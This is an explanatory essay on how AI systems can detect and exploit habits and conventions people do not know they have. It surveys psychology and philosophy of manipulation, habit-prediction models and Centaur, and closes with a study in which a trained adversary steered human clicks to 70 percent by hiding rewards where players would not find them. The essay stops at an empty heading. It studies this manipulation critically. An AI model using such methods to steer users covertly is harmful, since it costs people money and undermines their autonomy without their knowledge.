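# How AI systems can exploit habits and conventions that people do not know they have

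## Habits, heuristics and conventions, and why people miss their own

People do much of what they do each day without deciding to, and they seldom notice the patterns in their behaviour. An AI system trained on records of that behaviour can learn these patterns and act to trigger them, sometimes for the person's benefit and sometimes at the person's expense. In 2011 Neal, Wood, Wu and Kurlander studied people eating fresh or stale popcorn at the cinema. As *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023) recounts, the habitual popcorn eaters said that they disliked the stale popcorn but ate just as much of it. A seller who could identify these customers could use their habit to sell stale popcorn.

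### Telling a habit from a heuristic, a convention and a default

A *habit* is a response that a familiar cue sets off automatically, even when the person no longer wants its result. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit*, traces it to an association between cue and response that people learn by repeating the same action in the same setting. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that people use instead of fully weighing their options, as when a diner who knows nothing about wine orders the second-cheapest bottle. A *convention* is one of several workable ways to coordinate, such as driving on the right, that people follow because they expect others to. A *default* is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, as when a magazine subscription renews unless the reader cancels it.

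Habits, heuristics, conventions and defaults can be hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a man gets the same brand of coffee every week. If he buys it out of habit, he will keep buying it even after it starts to taste bad, though he may grumble. If he follows the heuristic "buy the brand you have heard of", he will drop the coffee when it tastes bad, but he will also drop a good one once a rival has advertised enough to seem more familiar. If he buys it because his office shares one machine and everybody brings the capsules that fit, he is following a convention, and he will change brands when he expects his colleagues to. If the coffee comes by standing order, it is a default, and it will keep coming even if he does nothing. The default is part of the arrangement, but it works because he tends to leave things alone.

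### How a habit outlives its reason

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a precursor to the popcorn study, an experiment on rats by Adams. Adams trained rats to press a lever for food and then, with no lever present, paired the food with illness. When the lever came back, rats with moderate training left it alone, but rats with extensive training kept pressing it.

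The usual explanation comes from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The score is the *reward*, a number that follows each action. The *policy* is the rule by which the learner picks an action in each situation, and learning means changing the policy so that more reward comes in. Thorndike's law of effect is an early version: an action that leads to reward becomes more likely. A modern "model-free" learner can do this with a table that holds one value for each action, correcting the value after every try:

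new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.1 and every press earns a reward of 1, the value of pressing climbs from 0 to about 0.65 after ten presses and above 0.99 after fifty. If the food then turns bad, the lever's entry in the table stays the same until the rat presses the lever and suffers for it. A "model-based" learner represents what leads to what, so it can work out before pressing that the lever gives food, that the food brings illness, and that there is no point in pressing.

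Planning of this kind takes more computation than using the table. Gershman and colleagues describe a proposal that planning governs behaviour early in learning and the table takes over as its values become accurate. When people have to hold something else in mind while choosing, their choices look more like those the table would produce. Engineers also train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, with clicks, purchases or users' ratings as the reward, so the terms "reward" and "policy" apply to these systems as well as to the people who use them.

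Experimenters have struggled to produce habits in people in the laboratory, and extra training often does not affect human volunteers as it affected Adams's rats. Some of the better evidence comes from habits that people already have. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) describe habitual runners who detected the words "running" and "jogging" faster after a subliminal prompt naming the sort of place where they usually ran. Prompts about the goals that they believed made them run, such as weight or health, had no such effect. Detecting a word faster is very different from going for a run, but the result fits the view of Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in everyday life*, that a habit shows in what people do and may leave no trace in what they think or say they intend.

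Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reanalysed data on action slips, the errors people make when an old routine takes over. They found that habitual responses start regardless of the person's current goal, though the responses can also be consistent with that goal. They therefore reject the view, held by some psychologists, that habits serve implicit goals. In practice, habits usually do fit people's goals. They save effort and tend to be right while circumstances stay the same, but they can cause errors when someone changes the circumstances and leaves the cue in place.

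### What holds a convention in place

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that everyone eats, sleeps and breathes, but none of these is a convention. People would go on eating if everyone else stopped. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained the difference through coordination problems, in which each person's best action depends on what the others do and more than one arrangement would suit them all.

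Two cars approach each other on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and collide otherwise. If a safe pass scores 1, a collision scores 0, and the other driver keeps right with probability *p*, then keeping right scores *p* on average and keeping left scores 1 − *p*. A driver should therefore keep right whenever *p* is above one half, and the choice depends only on what the other driver is likely to do. Roughly, Lewis counted a regularity as a convention when people follow it, expect one another to follow it, prefer to follow it if the others do, and would have preferred some alternative if the others had followed that instead. He also required common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows all this, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on.

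Before Lewis, Hume had argued that useful conventions would disappear if people did not know what behaviour to expect from one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* relates. Lewis's version requires a good deal of awareness. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, describe his conventions as resting on people's knowledge of one another's "self-consciously flexible behavior". Yet people can follow a convention without noticing it. Driving is a misleading example because the rule is written down. Most speakers could not say how long a pause has to last before the other person may start talking, but they take turns without trouble and find it rude when someone gets it wrong. It is also hard to see how a new convention could start in a large society if full common knowledge were necessary. It seems enough that people act on an expectation about others,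 whether or not they could state it.

Someone who can shift *p* can therefore change how people act under a convention without changing what any of them wants.

### What people think moves them

Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson's 1977 study is the classic demonstration that people can be wrong about their own reasons. In what they presented as a consumer survey, they asked some participants to choose among four different nightgowns and others to choose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Participants strongly favoured the item furthest to their right, as Bortolotti (2017) recounts in *Stranger than Fiction*. When the experimenters asked why, participants cited softness or colour and did not mention position.

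The main objection is that these answers may not have been mistakes about causes. Perhaps the position of the rightmost pair made it look brighter, so a participant who said "I chose it because it was the brightest" gave her true reason and was wrong only about how bright the stockings were. Or perhaps she took "why?" as a request to justify her choice and gave a good reason for buying stockings. Bortolotti grants that both may have happened some of the time but still finds Nisbett and Wilson's reading the most plausible. The second possibility is the stronger objection, because if the participant was only justifying her choice, we can learn little from her answer about what she knew. If the stockings on the right did look brighter to her, she still didn't know that their position was the cause, and a shopkeeper could exploit that.

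*Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) reports two studies that partly answer the objection, because they compared what people said about causes with a measure of the causes themselves. In the first, 809 adults took part online. They recalled a negative, positive or neutral memory, intended to set their mood, and then repeatedly pressed a left-hand or a right-hand key. The experimenters then asked whether they would help by doing some extra trials, with one key for "yes" and the other for "no". *Wake up and smell the habit* (Miller, 2022) reports that people who had practised the "no" key heavily were more likely to refuse than people who had practised both keys equally. They attributed their answer to mood. A few minutes of key pressing creates only a weak habit, and refusing the extra trials had no real consequences, but the experimenters controlled the practice, so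 the habit did cause some of the refusals.

The second study followed 112 American college students who drank coffee. They rated tiredness as about twice as important as habit in driving their drinking. But when they recorded their coffee and tiredness every two hours for a week, habit predicted their coffee drinking as well as tiredness did. This study is correlational and covers only one behaviour. Paying people for accurate answers did not correct their underestimate of habit. They also underestimated its role in other people's behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were merely justifying their own. Wood and Mazar, in *To break unhealthy habits, stop obsessing over willpower*, suggest that people find habit an unsatisfying explanation. They add that a student who blames tiredness will try going to bed early, which leaves the habit in place.

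People also seem to underestimate habit in others, so friends may not point out the habits a person misses. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults a map on which a commuter took the same route home either twice or eight times, and then opened a shortcut. Most predicted that the commuter would take it, including 94 percent of those who had seen two trips and 86 percent of those who had seen eight. By contrast, the paper cites work on virtual mazes in which most people, after nine runs along a route, overlooked half of the shortcuts that later opened. In a follow-up, 51 people estimated how likely a man called Bob was to miss the shortcut after 5 to 100 days of commuting. The instructions mentioned habit, and the estimates rose with the number of days but levelled off around one half. When another 33 people got the same question without the word "habit", the number of days made no significant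 difference.

Participants applied the idea of habit far more readily to door knobs than to the drive home. A new employee learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise, which is how the knobs at his home turn. Participants rated which way he would turn it, from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). They averaged 41, leaning towards the turn that jams the door. When his knobs at home turned clockwise, they averaged 83. In a later version, the average for the employee with counter-clockwise knobs at home was 33 when he was in a hurry and 64 when he hesitated first. So people do have a working theory of habit, including the effect of haste.

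Gershman and colleagues suspect that people explain behaviour by habit too seldom overall, but they leave the question open because they did not measure how often a real person in Bob's position would miss the shortcut. They suggest this may happen because planning takes conscious attention, so people notice themselves doing it, while habits mostly run without attention. Mazar and Wood's finding six years later about how people explain others' behaviour is consistent with this suspicion.

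### When using a habit becomes exploiting it

An agent can learn that someone always takes the first item on a list and do nothing worse with this than put the right item first. A working definition of *exploitation of habit* therefore needs more than the use of a regularity. An AI agent exploits a habit (or a heuristic, or a convention) when four things hold:

1. Its action depends on a regularity in people's behaviour that it has learned.
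2. It chooses the action for the response which that regularity produces.
3. The person ends up worse off by their own considered standards.
4. The person is unaware of the regularity, or unaware that the agent is using it.

The gain usually goes to the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

A learned regularity can describe a group rather than an individual. Suppose a streaming service automatically starts the next episode for every subscriber, having learned nothing about any one of them. Its action still depends on a learned regularity if the service kept the feature because trials showed that subscribers in general keep watching. If an engineer added the feature because it seemed tidy and nobody ever looked at the figures, the definition does not apply, however late people stay up watching. The test is whether the action would change if the regularity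 were missing from the data, which an experimenter with access to the system can check.

A system can "choose" an action under this definition without intending anything, as long as training selected the action for its reward. Suppose a shopping assistant trained on sales comes to show its most expensive product at the moment when people tap "OK" without reading. No engineer asked for this. Showing the product at that moment earned reward, so training raised the value of doing so, as it did for the lever.

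A company might reply that some product has to appear at that moment anyway. Defenders of nudges, the small changes in how options appear that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed to help people choose better, argue in a similar way. A cafeteria must put something at eye level, so they see no manipulation in choosing what goes there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, but that does not mean he may bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

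The definition requires a loss, which makes it narrower than ordinary moral talk. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman named Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping her resolution. Many people would say that the friend did something slightly wrong and was right to do it. By the definition here, he exploited nothing, because she ends up where she wanted to be. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, would object that online manipulation can cost people money, but they think the deeper harm is to autonomy. That may be true, but if every hidden influence counted as a loss simply for being hidden, the requirement that the person end up worse off would rule nothing out. The loss therefore has to be in something the person cares about apart from the method, such as money, time,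 or the company they meant to keep.

Awareness comes in degrees. A smoker trying to quit may know that seeing cigarette packs behind the till makes him buy them, and that the shop put them there for that reason. (Wood and Mazar note that making packs less visible in stores has cut purchases.) Buying them leaves him worse off by his own standards, but he can anticipate the effect and go to another shop, so this is temptation rather than exploitation. A person may know that firms rely on forgetfulness and still fail to notice a particular renewal. She is unaware in the sense that matters, because her general knowledge does not help her at the moment of choice.

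The same knowledge of habits can also be used to help the person, and this use is *accommodation*. Wood and Mazar cite a study in which people recycled more when the recycling bins stood right beside the trash cans they already used, instead of twelve feet away. The existing habit then helps people who want to recycle. Open persuasion also differs from exploiting a habit, because an argument loses no force when people are told exactly how it is supposed to work on them. People who are told that the expensive product appears whenever they tap without reading will probably start to read.

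Exploiting someone doesn't require lying to them, or even saying anything. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often if they hear that 90 percent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 percent die. Both statements are true, but a surgeon who uses the survival figure because he knows this and is paid per operation exploits the patients who would have been better off without surgery.

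### Where the theories of manipulation disagree about habits

Philosophers have mostly argued about manipulation, a broader notion that they distinguish from both coercion and rational persuasion. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence, which the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for this view because most people call them manipulative, even though they are hard to miss.

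Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) focuses instead on the target's resulting state of mind. It holds that beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what is relevant, and emotions ought to suit the situation, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short of these standards. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, and a promising one because it covers many of the standard cases and avoids counterexamples that seriously weakened theories of hidden influence. But it argues that the account "fails where it matters most". Like those theories, Noggle's account has difficulty with nagging, which need not leave anyone with a false belief or an unsuitable feeling.

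Habits divide the two accounts more sharply than nagging does. If someone put the question on the "no" key that the volunteers had practised, in order to get refusals, the hidden-influence view would plainly count this as manipulation. On Noggle's 1996 view, it is manipulation only if some mental state went wrong, and it is not obvious that any did. The volunteers would have pressed the key out of habit, without any false belief about the request or any inappropriate feeling. Treating their inattention to the question as the fault would imply that almost everything people do by habit, including tying their shoes, involves a fault of attention.

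Noggle's later "Mistake Account" (2025) is broader, covering any influence that works by inducing a mistake. Its mistakes include *akratic* choices, which people make against their own better judgement. It therefore includes the smoker at the till, whom the hidden-influence view leaves out because he knows what the display is for. It fits the key pressers less well, because people must have made a judgement before they can act against it.

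Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that manipulation can be defined by a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks cases of manipulation are united by their resemblance to clear cases and by the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. A cue that triggers a response regardless of what the person wants comes about as close to that metaphor as human behaviour gets. But Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, since much of it merely smooths over social awkwardness. His account would therefore settle whether using someone's habit counts as manipulation, but not whether it is objectionable.

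Michael Klenk's account of manipulation (2022) may suit machines better than the other accounts do. He argues that a manipulator influences people while disregarding whether the method reveals any reason for them to do what the manipulator wants. A policy trained on clicks alone contains nothing that checks for reasons. It is not clear from the account whether this counts as disregard, or whether only the company that trained the policy can disregard anything.

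## How a machine finds the pattern in a person's choices

A system has to find a habit before it can exploit or accommodate it, and it does this by predicting what the person will choose. Machines built from telephone relays could do this in the 1950s. Two researchers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built such machines to play matching pennies against people. In this game, each of two players secretly picks heads or tails. One player wins if the picks match, and the other wins if they differ. The machines played to match, so they won a round whenever they guessed the person's pick.

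In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, D. W. Hagelbarger (1956) justified building the first of these machines, SEER, by arguing that a machine that adjusted itself to a changing environment might be valuable to telephone companies, which serve large numbers of people whose needs change. SEER kept track of whether it had won each of the last two rounds and whether it had changed its pick between them. For each of the eight possible combinations, it stored whether repeating or changing its pick had lately been winning. It won about 53 percent of nearly 10,000 rounds against people.

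Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler machine. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) recounts from Shannon's memo that the machine secretly made its prediction before the player moved a lever left or right. It also distinguished eight situations, but from the player's side, such as having won, switched sides and then lost. The machine recorded whether the player then switched again or stayed. If the player had done the same thing the last two times in that situation, the machine predicted the player would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. *On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing machines* describes software versions of both machines. Shannon's beat Hagelbarger's, and a simple predictor based on recent context beat them both.

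### A table built by hand

An even simpler predictor ignores who won and looks only at the order of the choices. Suppose a woman presses a left and a right key, trying to be unpredictable, and produces this:

L R L R L L R L R L R R

The predictor goes through the sequence and counts what followed each pair of presses.

| Last two presses | Next was L | Next was R | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
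| L R | 4 | 1 | L |
| R L | 1 | 3 | R |
| L L | 0 | 1 | R |
| R R | 0 | 0 | none yet |

After LR she pressed L four times in five, and after RL she pressed R three times in four. The next time her last two presses are L and R, the predictor will guess L. Her sequence ends in RR, which has no entry, so the predictor guesses the thirteenth press from her last press alone. She has followed R with L four times in five, so it guesses L.

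The table overstates the predictor's accuracy because its counts already include the presses being predicted. Its predictions match eight of the ten presses that followed a pair. A machine making predictions during play would have had only the earlier presses to use. Its counts would have favoured one choice at only six of the ten presses, because at the other four the pair was new or the counts were tied. Four of those six predictions would have been right.

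Four in five is also weak evidence of a pattern, because a fair coin comes up heads at least four times in five about 19 percent of the time. If the woman followed LR with L 20 times out of 25, the evidence would be much stronger, because a fair coin comes up heads at least 20 times in 25 only about 0.2 percent of the time.

She switched keys on 9 of 11 occasions, which is the one suspicious feature of her sequence, since a coin would have switched on five or six. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* describes this *alternation bias* as a familiar finding in experiments that ask people to produce random sequences. It also says that a model in which each choice depends only on the one before cannot account for the longer patterns in people's sequences. That is a reason to count which key follows each pair and triple of choices.

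The bias probably comes from a mistaken idea of what chance looks like. People judge a sequence to be more random if it switches more often than a coin would. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), AI agents studied these judgements by proposing theories and testing them in experiments, which collected 23,104 responses from 359 people. In each of three separate runs, the agents arrived at a model that explained the responses much better than their starting theories. Hagelbarger and Shannon had to decide themselves which patterns to look for, but machines can therefore now do some of that work.

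### What a correct guess is worth

If a predictor is right with probability *p* and each round has a stake of one, it wins 1 with probability *p* and loses 1 with probability 1 − *p*. Its average gain per round is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

A predictor that is right 70 percent of the time gains an average of 0.4 per round, and one that is right half the time gains nothing. SEER was right 53 percent of the time, so it gained about 0.06 per round, slightly more than the house keeps on average from each dollar bet in American roulette.

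Outside the game, a wrong guess often costs much less than a right one earns. Suppose an online shop earns a dollar when a customer buys a suggested item without thinking, and loses a cent when she ignores the suggestion. The shop makes money if more than about 1 percent of its suggestions succeed. A predictor that seems weak in a laboratory may therefore still be profitable for a company.

In *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models*, Bocharov, Freedman and colleagues (2020) measured how predictable people are when they are trying not to be. They asked 34 volunteers to type 1,000 zeros and ones "as random as possible". They mainly wanted to know whether small simulated quantum circuits could predict the next digit, and these did about as well as the best conventional methods. They found that an accuracy of about 64 percent was achievable on average, or a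 gain of 0.28 per round. A few volunteers typed sequences so close to random that no predictor did better than a coin toss.

The volunteers typed 0 only slightly more often than 1, about 51.5 percent of the time on average, so nearly all the predictability came from the order of the digits. Predictors did best when they learned from the previous 100 to 150 digits. Fewer digits gave them too little to learn from, and Bocharov and colleagues think people's patterns probably changed over longer stretches.

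The researchers also collected more than a hundred sequences from volunteers who played against a live predictor. These players saw their gains and losses in dollars and could hit a jackpot or go broke. Their sequences were about as predictable as the others, so watching a machine beat them did not noticeably help people to become more random. (Someone who tossed a coin for each choice would hold any predictor to one half.)

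People who know what randomness is can still produce predictable sequences. *LT^2C^2* (2013) reports an experiment in which 38 students and graduates who had studied the theory of randomness each produced four sequences of 120 key presses. The researchers excluded 14 of the 152 sequences from their analysis because those sequences were extremely predictable. Some of the participants who produced them may have been bored, but boredom is common outside laboratories too.

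### Cues in gyms and hospitals

Trying to be random is an unusual task, and most habits depend on cues from the setting as well as on what the person did last. In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023) looked for such cues in the records of an American gym chain and of a company that monitors handwashing in hospitals with electronic badges. The records included over 12 million gym check-ins and over 40 million occasions when a hospital worker did or did not wash their hands. An earlier version of the study, in Buyalskaya's *Investigating Drivers of Repeated Behaviors in Field Data* (2021), covered 30,110 gym members and 3,124 hospital workers.

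The researchers fitted a separate model to each person. For a gym member, it predicts whether she will come on a given day from a weighted sum of cues:

log-odds of a visit = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (first cue) + *b*₂ × (second cue) + …

The candidate cues included the day of the week, the month, and the number of days since her last visit. The method, called LASSO, chooses the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

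prediction error + λ × (|*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + …)

The second term adds a penalty for every weight the model uses, scaled by λ. If a cue contributes too little to offset its penalty, its weight falls to zero, leaving a short list of cues for that person. The researchers held out about 15 percent of each person's record and tested the model on it.

They scored the models by a measure called AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen day when the member went than to a randomly chosen day when she did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In Buyalskaya's thesis, the average on the days kept back for testing was 0.77 for gym members, with the middle half between 0.70 and 0.85. For hospital workers the average was 0.78. Two gym members made ten and nine visits in March 2018, but the model for one scored well above 0.9 and the model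 for the other scored 0.55. Counting their visits would not have revealed this difference in how predictable they were.

People also differed in which cues mattered. The table shows the percentage of people for whom each cue raised the predicted chance of the behaviour, lowered it, or dropped out of the model.

| Behaviour and cue | Raised it | Lowered it | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym: more days since the last visit | 2 | 76 | 22 |
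| Gym: Monday | 57 | 11 | 32 |
| Gym: Saturday | 36 | 29 | 35 |
| Handwashing: entering a room rather than leaving | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Handwashing: colleagues' washing rate in that room | 66 | 2 | 32 |

The Saturday row shows most clearly what a model of the average member would miss. Such a model would find that Saturdays make little difference, because the members who favour them and those who avoid them nearly cancel each other out. Yet knowing whether a day was a Saturday helped to predict the behaviour of about two thirds of the members.

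These differences come with a warning in the study's supplementary materials. LASSO gives no margin of error for its weights, so there is no standard test of whether Saturday matters more to one person than to another. When two cues usually occur together, the method may also keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily. A model can therefore predict a woman's visits well from cues that don't cause them. A gym could still use the model to estimate how many towels it will need to wash, but if it tried to change her behaviour by changing a cue, it could pick the wrong one.

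In Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, Buyalskaya says that researchers using machine learning need not start with a hypothesis about a particular cue. They still have to decide which variables to include. The gym models selected from 25 variables that the researchers had listed. If a member went to the gym whenever she quarreled with her sister, her visits would look erratic in data that had no record of the quarrels.

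A predictable behaviour is not necessarily a habit. Someone may attend every Tuesday because that is when he has a babysitter, and he will stop as soon as he has a reason to. The records could not show whether people acted automatically. Buyalskaya and colleagues did find that the more predictable members responded less to a programme designed to increase attendance, as one would expect if they had habits. But the thesis found that unusually good or bad weather affected people no less once their attendance had become predictable. The predictable members probably included some people with habits and others who were fitting their visits around a schedule.

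Habits also take time to become visible, on average about six months for going to the gym and a few weeks for handwashing, according to Caltech. The estimates in the thesis came only from the 45 percent of gym members and 33 percent of hospital workers whose predictability rose along a smooth curve and levelled off.

### One model for many kinds of choice

The gym models know nothing about handwashing, and neither kind could guess what someone will order for lunch. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict human choices in general with a single model, Centaur. It is a *learner model*, meaning a model trained on records of human choices to predict a person's next choice. (A company can also use a learner model as a stand-in for people while it trains a system to steer them.)

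Binz and colleagues collected the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made about 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, with the instructions, the options and every choice in order. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model from Meta, further on these transcripts. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 percent of its size. Only the human choices counted towards the training score, so the model learned to predict what people did rather than the text of the instructions. The training took about five days on a single graphics processor, so almost any company could afford to copy it.

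The researchers trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made. The figure was about 57 percent for specialised psychological models and about 56 percent for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric averages calculated from the published scores. They are not comparable with the 64 percent for typed digits, because some of the experiments offered more than two options.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on kinds of experiments it was not trained on, including one on logical reasoning.

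Centaur also helped the researchers find a heuristic. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing how four experts of differing reliability had rated them. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices in words. Its proposed explanation was that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In those cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula that combined the two rules matched Centaur's accuracy, and anyone can read it. The same procedure would work on a shop's sales records, and the shop might find the resulting rule useful.

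Critics dispute the claim that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that did not come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs does not show that a system produces them the way people do. These objections seem right if Centaur is treated as a theory of cognition, but they are less reassuring about exploitation, because a company can use predictions of what a customer will click without being able to explain why.

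The missing mechanism could still matter to the company when conditions change. While the popcorn was fresh, it would have been easy to predict from past sales what the habitual eaters would do. Predicting what they would do with stale popcorn requires knowing whether they ate from habit or for the taste, and the old sales figures fit both explanations equally well. Centaur's success on new experiments shows that a model without an explicit mechanism can still predict choices after some changes, but it does not show which ones.

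### An average habit and one person's habit

Centaur has learned much more about people in general than about any particular person. Binz and colleagues used it to simulate participants in an experiment that separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was rewarded, feeding its own choices back into it. Some of the simulated participants planned, some repeated rewarded choices, and some did a mixture, much as real participants do. This shows that Centaur had learned what kinds of people there are, but it could not have identified which kind a particular person was without data on some of that person's choices.

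In the main tests, Centaur was given a transcript of the person's session so far before each prediction, and it had little other information about them. Binz and colleagues say that their data neglect individual differences, and they hope to add age, personality and social background so that later models can capture these differences. They also note that their participants came disproportionately from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, so even the average person Centaur models does not represent humanity as a whole.

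A habit that people show on average can be nearly useless for predicting an individual's choices. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) took two general theories of how people misunderstand chance and tested them on short strings of coin flips that people had made up. Guessing at random gave an average squared error of 0.25, and the theories reduced this by at most 0.0012. Knowing that each flip had a 53.5 percent chance of going a particular way would reduce it by about as much. Bocharov's predictors learned from a longer stretch of digits and did much better, at 64 percent, though the tasks differ enough that the comparison is only rough.

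A company that cares only about totals can make extensive use of an average habit with very little information about each person. Suppose a website wants to know whether more people accept an offer when it comes first on the page. If about half of visitors accept, showing each version to around 10,000 visitors will usually be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points, according to a standard calculation. The site needs only one choice from each visitor and never has to recognise them again.

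A machine needs repeated observations of a person to find their habit, and the time this takes depends on how often the behaviour occurs. For typed digits, 100 to 150 observations worked best, and a person can type that many in a few minutes. Buyalskaya and colleagues required at least 365 days of records from each gym member and 1,000 opportunities to wash their hands from each hospital worker. Hospital workers had about 50 opportunities a shift, so they could reach 1,000 in about 20 shifts. An app that someone opens forty times a day can therefore learn her habits far sooner than a travel agent who sees her every summer.

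A system does not have to choose between the two kinds of knowledge. It can begin with the average and give the person's own record more weight as the record grows. One standard way to do this is

prediction = (*k* × average + *n* × own rate) ÷ (*k* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has been in the situation, and *k* is the number of observations the average counts as. Suppose people in general press L after LR 60 percent of the time, and *k* is 10. The woman at the keys has pressed L four times in five, so the prediction for her is (10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8) ÷ 15, or about 67 percent. If she keeps to the same rate for 100 occasions, the prediction rises to about 78 percent. *k* should be large if people differ little from one another, because the average already describes her well, and small for something like Saturdays at the gym, where people differ widely.

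## Steering choices with a learned model of the chooser

Shannon's machine could guess which way a player would move the lever, but it could not influence that choice. A system that also controls what follows each choice can use its predictions to influence the next one. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained such a system and tested it on people.

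The simplest task used by Dezfouli and colleagues shows two squares side by side. A person makes 100 clicks, each on one of the squares, and sees a smiley face or a sad face after each click. Each smiley face is worth one cent. Before every click, the system, which the researchers call the adversary, decides whether each square would pay if clicked. It tries to raise the *target share*, the percentage of clicks that go to a square the researchers picked in advance.

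This would be easy if the adversary could reward every click on the target square and none on the other, so the rules required it to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session. Someone who clicked only one square would collect 25 cents, whichever square it was.

### Training against a stand-in

An adversary that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than volunteers can give it. The candidate adversaries in this study trained for up to 900,000 steps, so Dezfouli and colleagues had them practise on a learner model instead.

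They began with records of ordinary play from 484 people who had done the task without any adversary. To these they fitted a recurrent neural network, a program that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a few numbers that summarise what it has read. Ten numbers were enough here. After each click the network takes in which square the person clicked and whether it paid, updates its ten numbers, and gives a probability for each square on the next click. The researchers adjusted the network to make this sum as small as possible:

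loss = −Σ log(probability the model gave to the click the person made)

A click that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more. Unlike the hand-built table for the woman at the keys, the network learns what to remember, including how people react to being paid.

The researchers then froze the learner model, meaning they stopped adjusting it. Its ten running numbers kept changing, so it still reacted to rewards within a session, but always by the same rules.

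The adversary learned by deep Q-learning, which replaces the rat's table of values with a neural network. Before each click, it received the learner model's ten numbers and predicted probabilities, the trial number, and the number of rewards already assigned to each square. It then chose to reward the left square, the right square, both or neither. It scored a point whenever the learner model clicked the target. Its training favoured the highest total over the whole session, so it could give up a likely target click now to get several later. The resulting policy approximates a *best response*, the policy that scores highest against a given opponent. Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of training settings and kept the adversary with the highest target share in 2,000 simulated sessions.

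Finally, the researchers ran the system on new people. The learner model now followed each person's clicks instead of making its own choices, so its ten numbers summarised that person's session. The adversary took those numbers as input. The system therefore combined an average habit, learned from 484 other people, with what that person had done in the last few minutes.

The 157 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They clicked on the target 70 percent of the time. The figure would have been 50 percent if equal numbers of rewards had produced equal liking.

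### Rewards that nobody finds

The adversary did this largely by "burning" the rewards it had to put on the other square. Players see only the result of the square they click. If the adversary puts a reward on the other square just when the player is about to click the target, the reward counts towards the 25 and the player never sees it.

Predicting the player's clicks helps the adversary place rewards where the player is less likely to find them. If the player will click the target with probability *p*, a reward on the other square has a 1 − *p* chance of being found. If the adversary places all 25 rewards at moments when *p* is 0.9, the player will find two or three on average. If the adversary places them at random moments, a player who clicks the target 70 percent of the time will find seven or eight on average. If the player tosses a coin for each click, timing makes no difference.

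To see how the adversary used this, Dezfouli and colleagues ran it against the learner model and examined the sequences of rewards and choices. In one run, the adversary began by repeatedly rewarding choices of the target. Once the simulated player had settled there, it used up rewards on the other square and rewarded the target less often, which saved some rewards for later without the player losing much interest. When the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often until the player came back.

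In another run, the simulated player tended to try the other square, find no reward, and return to the target on the next click. So the adversary put a reward on the other square for exactly that next click. Checking an alternative now and then and dropping it when it yields nothing is reasonable, but it let the adversary use up a reward after every check with little risk that the player would collect it.

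Whether this counts as exploitation by the definition used here depends on what the player lost, and in this task Dezfouli and colleagues measured clicks rather than earnings. A player who always chose the target would have earned 25 cents, the average for someone choosing by coin toss. The loss is the additional money the player could have earned by exploring more, since a session with no overlapping rewards offers 50 cents in total.

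The squares also gave people no reason to prefer one to the other, whereas a shop selling anchovies may have to overcome a customer's dislike of them. The stakes were tiny too. With more money at risk, people would probably pay closer attention, but that would not have shown them the burned rewards, which only someone with access to the full schedule, such as an auditor, could see.

### Errors and trust

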